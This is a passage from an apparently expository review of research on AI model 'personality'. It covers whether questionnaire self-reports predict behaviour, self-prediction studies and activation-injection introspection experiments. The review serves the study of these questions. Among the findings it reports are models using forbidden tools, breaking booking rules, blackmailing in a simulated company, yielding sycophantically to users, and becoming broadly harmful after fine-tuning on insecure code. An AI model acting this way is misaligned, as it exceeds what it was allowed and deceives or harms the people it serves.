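This formula does not include the statements on other scales. Suppose a model's answers correlate only because it tends to give flattering ones, and that all its answers about conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at 0.3, both within each trait and between the two. Each nine-statement scale then has an alpha of 0.79. If a researcher pools all 18 statements into one scale, alpha rises to 0.89, even though the scale mixes two traits.

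Sühr and colleagues obtained an average alpha of 0.94 for Llama 2 in the same experiment in which the five-factor model fitted it worst. In the audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, alpha was higher for the models than for the real employees in 79 per cent of comparisons. In *MindShift* (2025), researchers gave models the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and found alphas mostly around 0.8, similar to those in people. They concluded that the test is valid for models. Their better evidence came from a scale built into the MMPI to catch inconsistent answers, which identified some models whose results should not be trusted.

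### Which explanations repeated questionnaires can separate

If the inventory is a faulty instrument, its scores should change with details unrelated to the trait, and in many models they do. The results with rewritten statements are evidence against one explanation, that the problem is human subject matter such as feeling blue. The format could still be the problem, because the model still had to reply with only a digit and guess when unsure. A questionnaire based on how models behave would differ more from the human original. Most of these experiments did not record behaviour, so they can't show whether it stays steady when the scores change.

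These results bear on whether a trait profile belongs to the model's weights or to a particular conversation or persona. Reordering affects a model only through the earlier part of the conversation, and an assigned persona accounts for nearly all the variance in self-reported ADHD. Both findings fit the view that a conversation or persona has the profile and that the weights can produce many. The error correlation $r$ from the averaging formula would help to settle this. A high $r$ would mean that each conversation has its own leaning, while a low $r$ would mean that the answers scatter independently around whatever profile the weights have. Lin cautions that a model continues the text in front of it, so its later answers may agree with its first for that reason alone, even if the first came from an accident of wording.

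Factor analysis could show that human trait words don't fit models and that other words would describe them better. So far it has found either arbitrary factors or a single broad dimension of seeming good. Both results may reflect how researchers created their respondents. A large set of different models, like the 50 in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, is a better sample because those respondents really differ.

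Questionnaires alone can't distinguish between poor self-knowledge, narrow traits and the absence of any trait. Suppose three models rate the statement "Can be somewhat careless", and each answers 2 on one run and 4 on the next. The first always checks its work but has no information about this habit. The second is careful with files and careless with arithmetic, and the statement doesn't specify the kind of task. The third has no settled way of working. Only a record of what the models did would tell them apart.

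## Questionnaire scores compared with behaviour

Several research teams have tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behaviour. They give the model a questionnaire about a trait and set it tasks in which the trait ought to show. A questionnaire takes much less work than observing the model on tasks, but it can replace observation only if its scores predict behaviour.

### Twelve models and four tasks

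*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) gave 12 post-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to goals. The models ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study then gave the same models four tasks adapted from psychology.

For risk-taking, the team asked the model how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over if some won points and the others lost points and ended the game. For social bias, the model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" under the labels "Black" and "White". For honesty, it answered a factual question, rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and later rated its confidence in the same answer again. For sycophancy, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on a moral dilemma and was then given the dilemma again, with a user who took the opposite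 view.

Research on people suggests how most of the traits should relate to these behaviours. For example, extraverts take more risks, and agreeable people are more likely to flatter. Han and colleagues tested whether each model's scores were related to its behaviour in the same way. Only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

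Across all associations, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64 per cent, GPT-4o 68 per cent and Qwen3 235B 82 per cent. Only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance. If all 12 models were at chance, at least one would still land above its 95 per cent confidence interval by luck about a quarter of the time ($1 - 0.975^{12} \approx 0.26$). But all three high scorers are large models, so self-reports may become more informative with size.

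### Why a steady trait would not show up

The headline figures come from a separate regression for each model. Each regression used 27 runs, which combined three short system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. Suppose that a model is truly cautious and knows it. On run $i$, its caution score is $x_i = \mu + e_i$ and the number of cards it turns over is $y_i = \nu + u_i$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are its steady levels and $e_i$ and $u_i$ are accidents of that run. Then

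$$\mathrm{cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{cov}(e, u).$$

The comparison no longer includes the steady levels. The questionnaire and the card game were separate requests, so random sampling variation in one did not affect the other. Changes in prompt or temperature could shift both, but the regressions adjusted for these. The expected correlation is therefore close to zero, even for a model with a perfectly stable trait and perfect self-knowledge.

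In some cases, a model's trait score varied too little for the regression to be informative, so the analysis excluded some of the steadiest self-descriptions. Han and colleagues also found that post-training cuts the variability of Big Five self-reports by 40 per cent. They take this as a sign of a more settled personality, but it also removes variation that their regressions needed.

By chance alone, about 5 per cent of the associations should have been significant, but 24 per cent were. Prompts and temperatures may still have moved some scores and behaviours together, or the regressions may have treated repeated answers as more independent than they were. Accidental associations of either kind would match the direction found in humans about half the time, as these did.

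The comparison also assumes that human trait-behaviour links are the right standard. If a model resisted pressure from users in exactly the runs where it rated itself most agreeable, its score would predict its behaviour very well, but the study would count this as a mismatch.

Some of the tasks may not measure the trait in a model at all. Suppose three of the 32 cards are bad, each good card earns 10 points and a bad one loses 50. After $k$ good cards, turning another raises the expected score only if $10(29-k) > 3 \times 50$, which means $k < 14$. The prompt told the models to maximise their points, so the right answer is 14 or 15 cards, whatever the player's temperament. The models had to reply with a single number and no working, so a model that answered 25 may have been bad at arithmetic rather than reckless. The honesty task has a similar problem, because a person can be overconfident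 without being dishonest.

### Personas in questionnaires and in decisions

Han and colleagues ran another experiment that avoided the problem of too little variation by creating the differences through instructions. They told models to be, for instance, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and then tried to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given this persona. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{\beta}$. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy, which leaves them almost unchanged.

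The 0.03 comes from one of three wordings of the persona. Across all three, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The largest effect was statistically significant but far smaller than the effect on self-reports. A persona with strong self-regulation also raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game.

This is better evidence of a gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour, though the model could take its questionnaire answers from the persona prompt. A compassionate person also has no particular reason to reverse a moral verdict because someone disagrees. And if a model responds to disagreement the same way under a persona prompt, that looks more like a settled disposition of the default assistant or the weights than something the prompt can remove.

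Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, chose their tasks more carefully. They wrote short scenarios for the Big Five, tested them on Chinese-speaking volunteers, and kept the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports. In one, the respondent is buying a plain cup for the office and says how much extra they would pay for a purely artistic upgrade, and why. A high bid counts towards openness. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, so even in people a questionnaire is only a modest guide to a single decision. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team used them in part to select the scenarios.

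The team gave 14 models personas meant to score 4 or 2 on a trait, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 12 of them, the decisions missed the target by more than the self-reports did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, missed by an average of 0.12 in its self-reports and 0.55 in its decisions.

But the personas did change the models' decisions as well as their self-descriptions. A model that ignored the personas and scored $D$ on a trait, somewhere between 2 and 4, would miss the high target by $4 - D$ and the low one by $D - 2$, which average to 1. The decisions of the 14 models missed by 0.59 on average, and the worst model missed by 0.92. The sycophancy and card tasks had mostly failed to show this effect on decisions. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues used scenarios in which the trait was clearly relevant to the choice.

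### Comparing models with one another

Comparing many models avoids the problem with regressions inside a single model, because a steady trait then appears as a steady difference between models. Contreras (2026) made such a comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Instead of using human trait words, Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with a mistaken user and adding disclaimers. Most were statements to rate from 1 to 5, like "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The rest described a situation and offered four possible responses.

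Contreras gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model, in a new conversation each time. Factor analysis grouped 100 of the items into five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors were reproducible, unlike many of those in studies of human inventories. The two halves of the runs gave almost the same factors, and so did most analyses that left out one developer's models, although verbosity depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. No correlation between these factors and the Big Five was large enough to be statistically reliable with 25 models.

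To sample behaviour, he sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 answers for the five traits. Three language models rated all 2,500, and none rated a model from its own developer.

On average, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The model judges' ratings matched the human ratings much more closely, with a correlation of 0.51.

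### The reliability ceiling

A low correlation can also result from noisy ratings. Each model's human score rested on about 37 ratings, and different people can judge the same answer differently. Write the human score as $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the score that unlimited ratings would give and $e$ is error unrelated to anything else. The reliability of the ratings, $r_{yy}$, is the share of the variance in $y$ that comes from $t$. For any self-report score $x$,

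$$\mathrm{corr}(x,y) = \mathrm{corr}(x,t)\sqrt{r_{yy}}.$$

Even a self-report that matched $t$ perfectly should therefore correlate with the actual ratings at only $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$. Contreras estimated the reliability by randomly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. For verbosity it was 0.31, which gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$. The observed correlation between self-reported and rated verbosity was 0.40, or about 71 per cent of the ceiling. The models may therefore have described their verbosity fairly well, with noise in the ratings lowering the correlation.

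| Trait | What a high self-report claims | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with model judges | Ceiling for self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
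| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The ceilings in the table also account for the very small error in the self-reports. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling still gives values between −0.18 and 0.26 for the four traits other than verbosity, so noisy ratings do not explain the gap.

The verbosity result is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. An analysis that treated each request separately gives the result some support, with an average correlation of 0.22. Self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (0.12), so if it predicts anything, it is closer to an impression of unrequested extras than to length.

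### The case of guardedness

Of the five traits, guardedness is the closest to what the office manager's colleague meant by "cautious", and observers agreed on it most. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62 and correlated at 0.63 with the model judges' ratings. Neither figure could be so high if the models did not differ in guardedness or if the raters had been guessing. Yet the models' self-reported guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

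Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.98 standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above. The questionnaire scores correctly ranked Llama 4 Maverick as the more guarded of the two, but they did not show how guarded either model was.

One reason to hesitate over the correlation of −0.14 is that it uses ratings of all 20 requests, only four of which were meant to bring out guardedness. On those four, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Under Doris's rule about evidence, these four requests are the better test, since a recipe or a restaurant recommendation gives a guarded model little chance to show it. But each model had only six to nine ratings on them, and the result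 is not significant. The requests also called for degrees of caution, whereas many of the questionnaire's statements are about outright refusal. More ratings of the right kind may show that guardedness resembles verbosity.

### Whether human trait words are to blame

Earlier questionnaires that asked chatbots about human traits failed, and a questionnaire about chatbot behaviour mostly failed too. Contreras concludes that borrowed human vocabulary cannot explain the gap between scores and behaviour. This is strong evidence that replacing "agreeable" with a word better suited to software would not be enough.

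A mismatch between questionnaire scores and behaviour doesn't rule out that other trait words could fit the models' behaviour. The five factors came from the models' answers to the questionnaire, so they show which self-descriptions go together, and the behaviour could group differently. For example, statements about adding disclaimers and about offering further help both count towards verbosity, but a model might do one constantly and the other never. To find trait words that fit the behaviour, a researcher would need to run the factor analysis on what the models did.

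The word "guardedness" seems adequate, since people and model judges applied it to the same models without relying on the questionnaire's statistics. But observers barely agreed about deference, and every model rated its own deference between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale, which left little difference for the ratings to track.

Contreras also found that the questionnaire's two kinds of question ranked the models in unrelated orders. For the same 12 kinds of behaviour, the models' ratings of statements had an average correlation of −0.07 with their choices in described situations. Both were self-reports about the same behaviour, so the trait words cannot account for the difference. The form of the question seems to matter as much as its subject.

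### How looking good distorts the comparison

Yang and colleagues measured how far self-reports differ from decisions in absolute terms. They subtracted a model's decision score $D_i$ on each of the Big Five from its self-report score $K_i$ and averaged the squares:

$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2.$$

The average gap between self-ratings and decisions was 0.445 for people. The models' gaps ranged from 0.189 for Qwen3 1.7B to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5, and 11 of the 14 models had a larger gap than people did. A small gap can occur without self-knowledge. Qwen3 1.7B gave mostly middling self-ratings and made mostly middling decisions, so the two could seldom differ by much.

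Much of the gap arises because the models describe themselves flatteringly. Thirteen of the 14 reported less neuroticism than their decisions showed. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08, almost the lowest possible score, while its decisions scored 3.39. People's averages on the two measures were close, at 2.82 and 2.89, largely because the team converted the decision scores to the scale of people's self-reports. That conversion hides any flattery typical of people, so the models' gaps show how much more they flatter themselves than people do.

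The published scores give little sign that self-reports rank the models correctly, which they could do even if every model exaggerated its virtues equally. Across the 14 models, the correlation between self-reports and decisions ranges from −0.42 for neuroticism to 0.45 for conscientiousness and averages about −0.03. With so few models, none of the five correlations is distinguishable from zero, but the average is consistent with the one Contreras found using a different questionnaire and different tasks.

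*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found cases in which models' ranking by test score was partly the reverse of their ranking by behaviour. Its tests of sexism, racism and morality were related to one another much as they are in people, with models that scored higher on sexism tending to score higher on racism ($r = 0.47$). The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with this behaviour. Larger models within a family tended to have lower racism scores, yet steered Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods more strongly. The difference in quality between the neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white users was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, on an index that combines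 income, rent, unemployment and similar measures.

The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Model size may also matter. Steering people by race requires information about which parts of Chicago are rich, and a small model may seem fair because it lacks that information. A large model has more information about cities and is also better at picking the answer that looks good on a racism scale. Larger models would then get lower racism scores but steer more, even if the questionnaire measured no attitude that also affects steering.

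Using language models as judges can make a questionnaire seem more accurate than it is. Contreras found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) in one of several possible comparisons, and the length and formatting of the answers did not explain it. Models may learn a common idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate one another.

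### What the gap says about the instrument and about the trait

A questionnaire predicts behaviour only if its score tracks the trait and the trait shows in the behaviour. When the prediction fails, either condition may be unmet. Han and colleagues could not determine which in their experiment with 12 models, because they used a single task for each kind of behaviour and had no independent evidence that it revealed a trait. Regardless of the tasks, their regressions would have missed a steady trait.

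Independent observers, both people and model judges, agree that some models are more guarded than others, so the models do behave differently and their self-reports are at fault. The observers' agreement about deference is too weak to show whether there is a trait to report. The mismatch between self-reported and observed guardedness therefore counts against the claim that models know their own character, which folk character theory does not need. It does not count against the claims that traits persist and predict behaviour.

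The reliability estimate is also not evidence that a trait holds across many kinds of request, because it was based only on observers' ratings of answers to the same 20 requests. A model could be more guarded than its rivals on average because of two or three of those requests and behave like the others on the rest. The office manager would learn more about how a model will treat her shared folders by watching it tidy a copy of them than by consulting its questionnaire scores or its average rating.

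Part of the gap may also arise because traits belong to individual conversations rather than to the model as a whole. Yang and colleagues normally gave the questionnaire and the scenarios in separate conversations. When they put both into one conversation, the average gap for seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.834 to 0.350. The reordering results would also fit this explanation. However, a model can still read its questionnaire answers when both tests are in one conversation, so the questionnaire may instead be creating the consistency it was meant to detect.

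When a model's self-report clearly fails to match its behaviour, the model may lack information about its own habits, or it may have that information but lose it when converting a habit into a number from 1 to 5. The scale gives no standard of comparison, and a model has no obvious way to compare its refusal rate with those of other models. A fairer test of self-knowledge would be to ask the model to predict something specific, such as whether it will refuse a particular request, and then send the request.

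## Models predicting and describing themselves

A model's prediction of its own behavior is easy to check, because an experimenter can ask the model how often it will do something and then count how often it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with nine existing tests. Eight measure conduct: bias by age, sex and race in decisions such as loans, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking rules, handing customers over to a human agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail in a simulated company. The ninth measures accuracy on exam questions. The 12 entries were six small and medium-sized models and two versions of three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), one with written reasoning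 and one without.

To test how often a model gives way to users, Blandfort and Pawar have it answer 20 exam questions in each of many subjects. The user then insists that a different option is right, and the experimenters measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. They also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so a model does well if it can tell in which subjects it is more likely to give way. Llama 3.3 70B predicted zero for every subject, which was scored as 0 because a constant prediction does not rank the subjects.

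Blandfort and Pawar also estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each test. Like the ceiling on the ratings in Contreras's study, this is the highest correlation that a perfect forecast could reach. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and test because the rates were too noisy or the behaviour never occurred. The averages for the other 93 were as follows.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
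|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact items | 0.28 |
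| Other models, each about itself, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

### Whose behaviour the predictions describe

The models predicted their own behaviour considerably better when they saw the exact items. But their answers about AI agents in general predicted it just as well as their answers about themselves, and the other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better. The last row of the table has an advantage over the rest because it uses what the other models actually did in the same conditions.

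The control question, which asks a model about AI agents in general, does not appear to be a second test of self-knowledge. If models answered it by drawing on knowledge of themselves, their answers should fit their own behaviour better than that of other models, but they fit only slightly better. Predictions from the exact items correlated at 0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Giving models their own record rather than another model's also did not help.

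Blandfort and Pawar also found that the predictions were stable, with a split-half reliability between 0.8 and 0.95 across repeated answers, but they fitted AI assistants as a class. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the models learned this description from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in training rewarded them for tracking their own habits.

Models' predictions may still contain a little information specific to themselves. After controlling for the other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items correlated at 0.12 with a model's own rates (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly in the tests of demographic bias and of giving way to users. This could reflect self-knowledge, or a good reading of the items that was not reflected in the other models' average.

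### How much of the behaviour belongs to one model

Poor forecasts would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing particular to know. To estimate how much there is, Blandfort and Pawar take the correlation $r$ between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and divide it by the noise ceiling $c$. The model-specific share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

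Suppose a test measures how often models delete files without asking in five kinds of folder. The rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent for the other models, and 20, 10, 50, 30 and 40 per cent for the office manager's model. The two sets of rates correlate at 0.6. If the noise ceiling is 0.9, the model-specific share is $1-(0.6/0.9)^2 \approx 0.56$, so a little over half of the reliable variation is specific to the office manager's model. Leaving out the ceiling would give 0.64, because some sampling error would be counted as model-specific variation.

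The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. The second figure is rough because it comes from only seven tasks, and the models had more in common on another set of tasks from the same test. Self-prediction is also hard on the airline test, because the model has to predict a long conversation from only its opening.

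Demographic bias is a better case, because the share was 0.76 and the model saw everything that determined its decision. Its predictions about itself still correlated with its behaviour at 0.26, the same as its predictions about AI agents in general. Models can therefore differ markedly from one another without being able to report how they differ.

Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound on what a model could report, because the model may be unable to put some stable differences into words. A large share also doesn't necessarily amount to a trait. For example, the office manager's model deletes freely in the third kind of folder and seldom in the second. That pattern could repeat every week and still not fit a description such as "cautious" or "reckless".

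The share also misses the most ordinary difference in character. If the model deleted files exactly 30 percentage points more often than the others in every kind of folder, it would be far more reckless, but its share would be zero because its rates would rise and fall with theirs. For the same reason, the correlations in the table show whether a model can tell where it misbehaves most, but not whether it can tell that it misbehaves more than other models.

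The test of forbidden tools gives some evidence on that second question. All the models predicted that they would never use a forbidden tool. This was correct for GPT-5.5, which never used one in the test conditions, though the correlation does not reflect that accuracy. It was wrong for most of the others, which used forbidden tools in roughly 40 per cent of cases on average. Since every model gave the same answer, the answers could not show which models would use forbidden tools.

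### Flattery, size and training

Naming the model as the subject did change its answers in one way, by making them more favorable. In the six tests where a high rate is bad, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves.

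Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, mostly removes the tendency to err on the flattering side, but the typical error across all the tests was about the same size for both questions, at 25 and 27 points. In the test of chasing points, models working from a description put their own rate 2 points too low on average and the rate for AI agents 31 points too high.

Part of the bias comes from how models interpret the question. When asked what they would do, they often state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly 0, but when asked the same question about AI agents, they estimate a frequency. People also state a policy when they say "I would never hit a child." Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, so they can admit to something embarrassing without revealing which items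 apply. The predictions did not improve, which suggests that the models lacked the information and were not simply withholding it.

The study detected no advantage for larger models. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for larger models than for smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The study included only three larger models, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the larger models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better.

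Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, which means they trained them further on a chosen set of examples. The examples recorded how often each model had answered yes to various families of questions. They then asked the models to predict their own agreement bias on topics left out of the training. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from −0.17 to 0.72. But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and its new self-description partly described how it had behaved before the training.

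The skill did not generalise far. After training on 30,000 examples of a different kind, Llama became much better at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, with accuracy rising from 46 to 74 per cent, but its self-reports on the behavioural tests barely improved, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the information that determines a reply is already present in the model while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer, whereas information about how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations is not present during a single one.

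### Models trained into a habit

In other experiments, models' self-descriptions did follow their own behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions or write insecure code, using examples that never named the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) recount in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that the models could afterwards describe what they had learned to do.

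Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, scored the worst of ten replies to each, and had the model rate itself on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest.

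On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models scored close to zero for both measured and self-rated harm. After the trivia training, they averaged 0.71 for measured harm and 0.62 for self-rated harm. Across 15 versions of the models, the rankings by measured and self-rated harm correlated at 0.79, which is far better than anything in the table of self-predictions.

The change these models reported was very large, though, and it affected nearly everything they wrote. A model that writes like a villain may call itself evil because villains in its training text do, without using any information about its own past behavior. The second round of training gives some support to this reading, since it lowered the trivia models' self-rated harm to 0.14 but their measured harm only to 0.43. The gap came from the two smaller model sizes, which rated themselves much less harmful but kept giving harmful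 replies. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because measured harm was based on the worst of ten replies, which will look worse than a typical one.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have traced this kind of self-description to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. Such a vector could account for a broad change in both how a model behaves and how it describes itself. It would be less useful for reporting that the model gives way to users more on law than on chemistry. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Models can report that training has made them generally malicious or reckless and still have no information about the finer habits that distinguish one ordinary assistant from another.

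### Detecting a planted concept

A model could also have access to what is happening inside it at the moment of answering. To test this, an experimenter needs to know what the right answer is, and can make sure of it by planting something. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations $a_c$ that a request to talk about some concept $c$, such as bread, produced in Claude models, and subtracted the average activations $\bar a$ for other words. The difference, $v_c = a_c - \bar a$, represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the activations $h$ in one layer while the model was dealing with an unrelated prompt:

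$$h' = h + \alpha v_c,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that the experimenter might have injected a thought and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the effect wasn't a general tendency to say yes. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained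 calm.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, the influence must not run through the model's own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as one of its own states rather than merely being influenced by it. The experiments support the first three conditions, but Lindsey grants that they provide only indirect evidence for the fourth.

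Much of the later work concerns that last requirement. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The detection is also unreliable, because at many layers the injected model was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection, and at one of the better settings Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

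Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting their internal states. In the original design, every injection also made the trial unusual, so a model that only noticed something unusual would score just as well. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

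Zou, Sun and colleagues answer part of this objection in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions, and asked the model to identify the position. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters were right in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and random injections of the same size did not produce this accuracy. A general sense of oddity would not reveal the position. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, and one of the models reported an injection in more than a third of the trials without one. They also reply that noticing an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

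How much a model reports depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what was left from earlier in the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how such introspection could work, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 1 per cent. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

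Post-training also has a large influence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that pretrained models reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Models could tell the difference after developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They did so most reliably when answering in their usual role as an assistant, so if this is self-knowledge, it belongs mainly to the default assistant. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection in one model from 11 to 64 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. Models may therefore have more access to their internal states than they normally show, because post-training also teaches them to deny having thoughts.

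*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models, none above 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' answers distinguished the two no better than chance. Yet a simple classifier reading the activations of two of the models detected the alteration 75 and 96 per cent of the time, so the information was present even though the untrained models did not report it. A model trained for the task made no errors in 200 trials. Small size can't fully explain the failure, because Zou and colleagues got positive results from models just as small. They probably made the task easier by choosing their concepts carefully and asking for a position.

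### Passing states and lasting dispositions

None of this shows that a model can know its own character. An injected concept is present while the model answers, whereas a disposition such as caution is a fact about what the model would do in many conversations, most of which never take place. A man may know that he feels nervous now without realizing that he is a nervous person, which his wife may know even when she can't see how he feels.

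Models' reports of their passing states are unreliable when given as ratings, the form that questionnaires require. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models, of 1 to 27 billion parameters, rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9 at each turn of a conversation. They compared the ratings with measurements of the same states in the models' activations. Even where rating and measurement were clearly related, the state before the question accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average, while the state just after the question accounted for 14 per cent. Asking the question shifted the measured state by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. A rating tracked the state it was meant to measure more closely than it tracked the other three in only 9 of 32 cases.

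If introspection doesn't reveal a disposition to a model, the model could still learn about it from a record of its past behavior. People remember much of what they have done, and friends and colleagues remind them of the rest, but a model normally has only the current conversation. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied a record, self-prediction improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record. The office manager therefore doesn't need the model to interpret her log of its behavior.

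### The comparison with human introspection

People are poor at introspection too. The classic source is *Telling more than we can know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often guess at plausible reasons for their behaviour and believe they have observed them. Psychologists did not generally conclude from this that the shoppers had no character. The main challenge to broad human traits came from studies of what people do in different situations.

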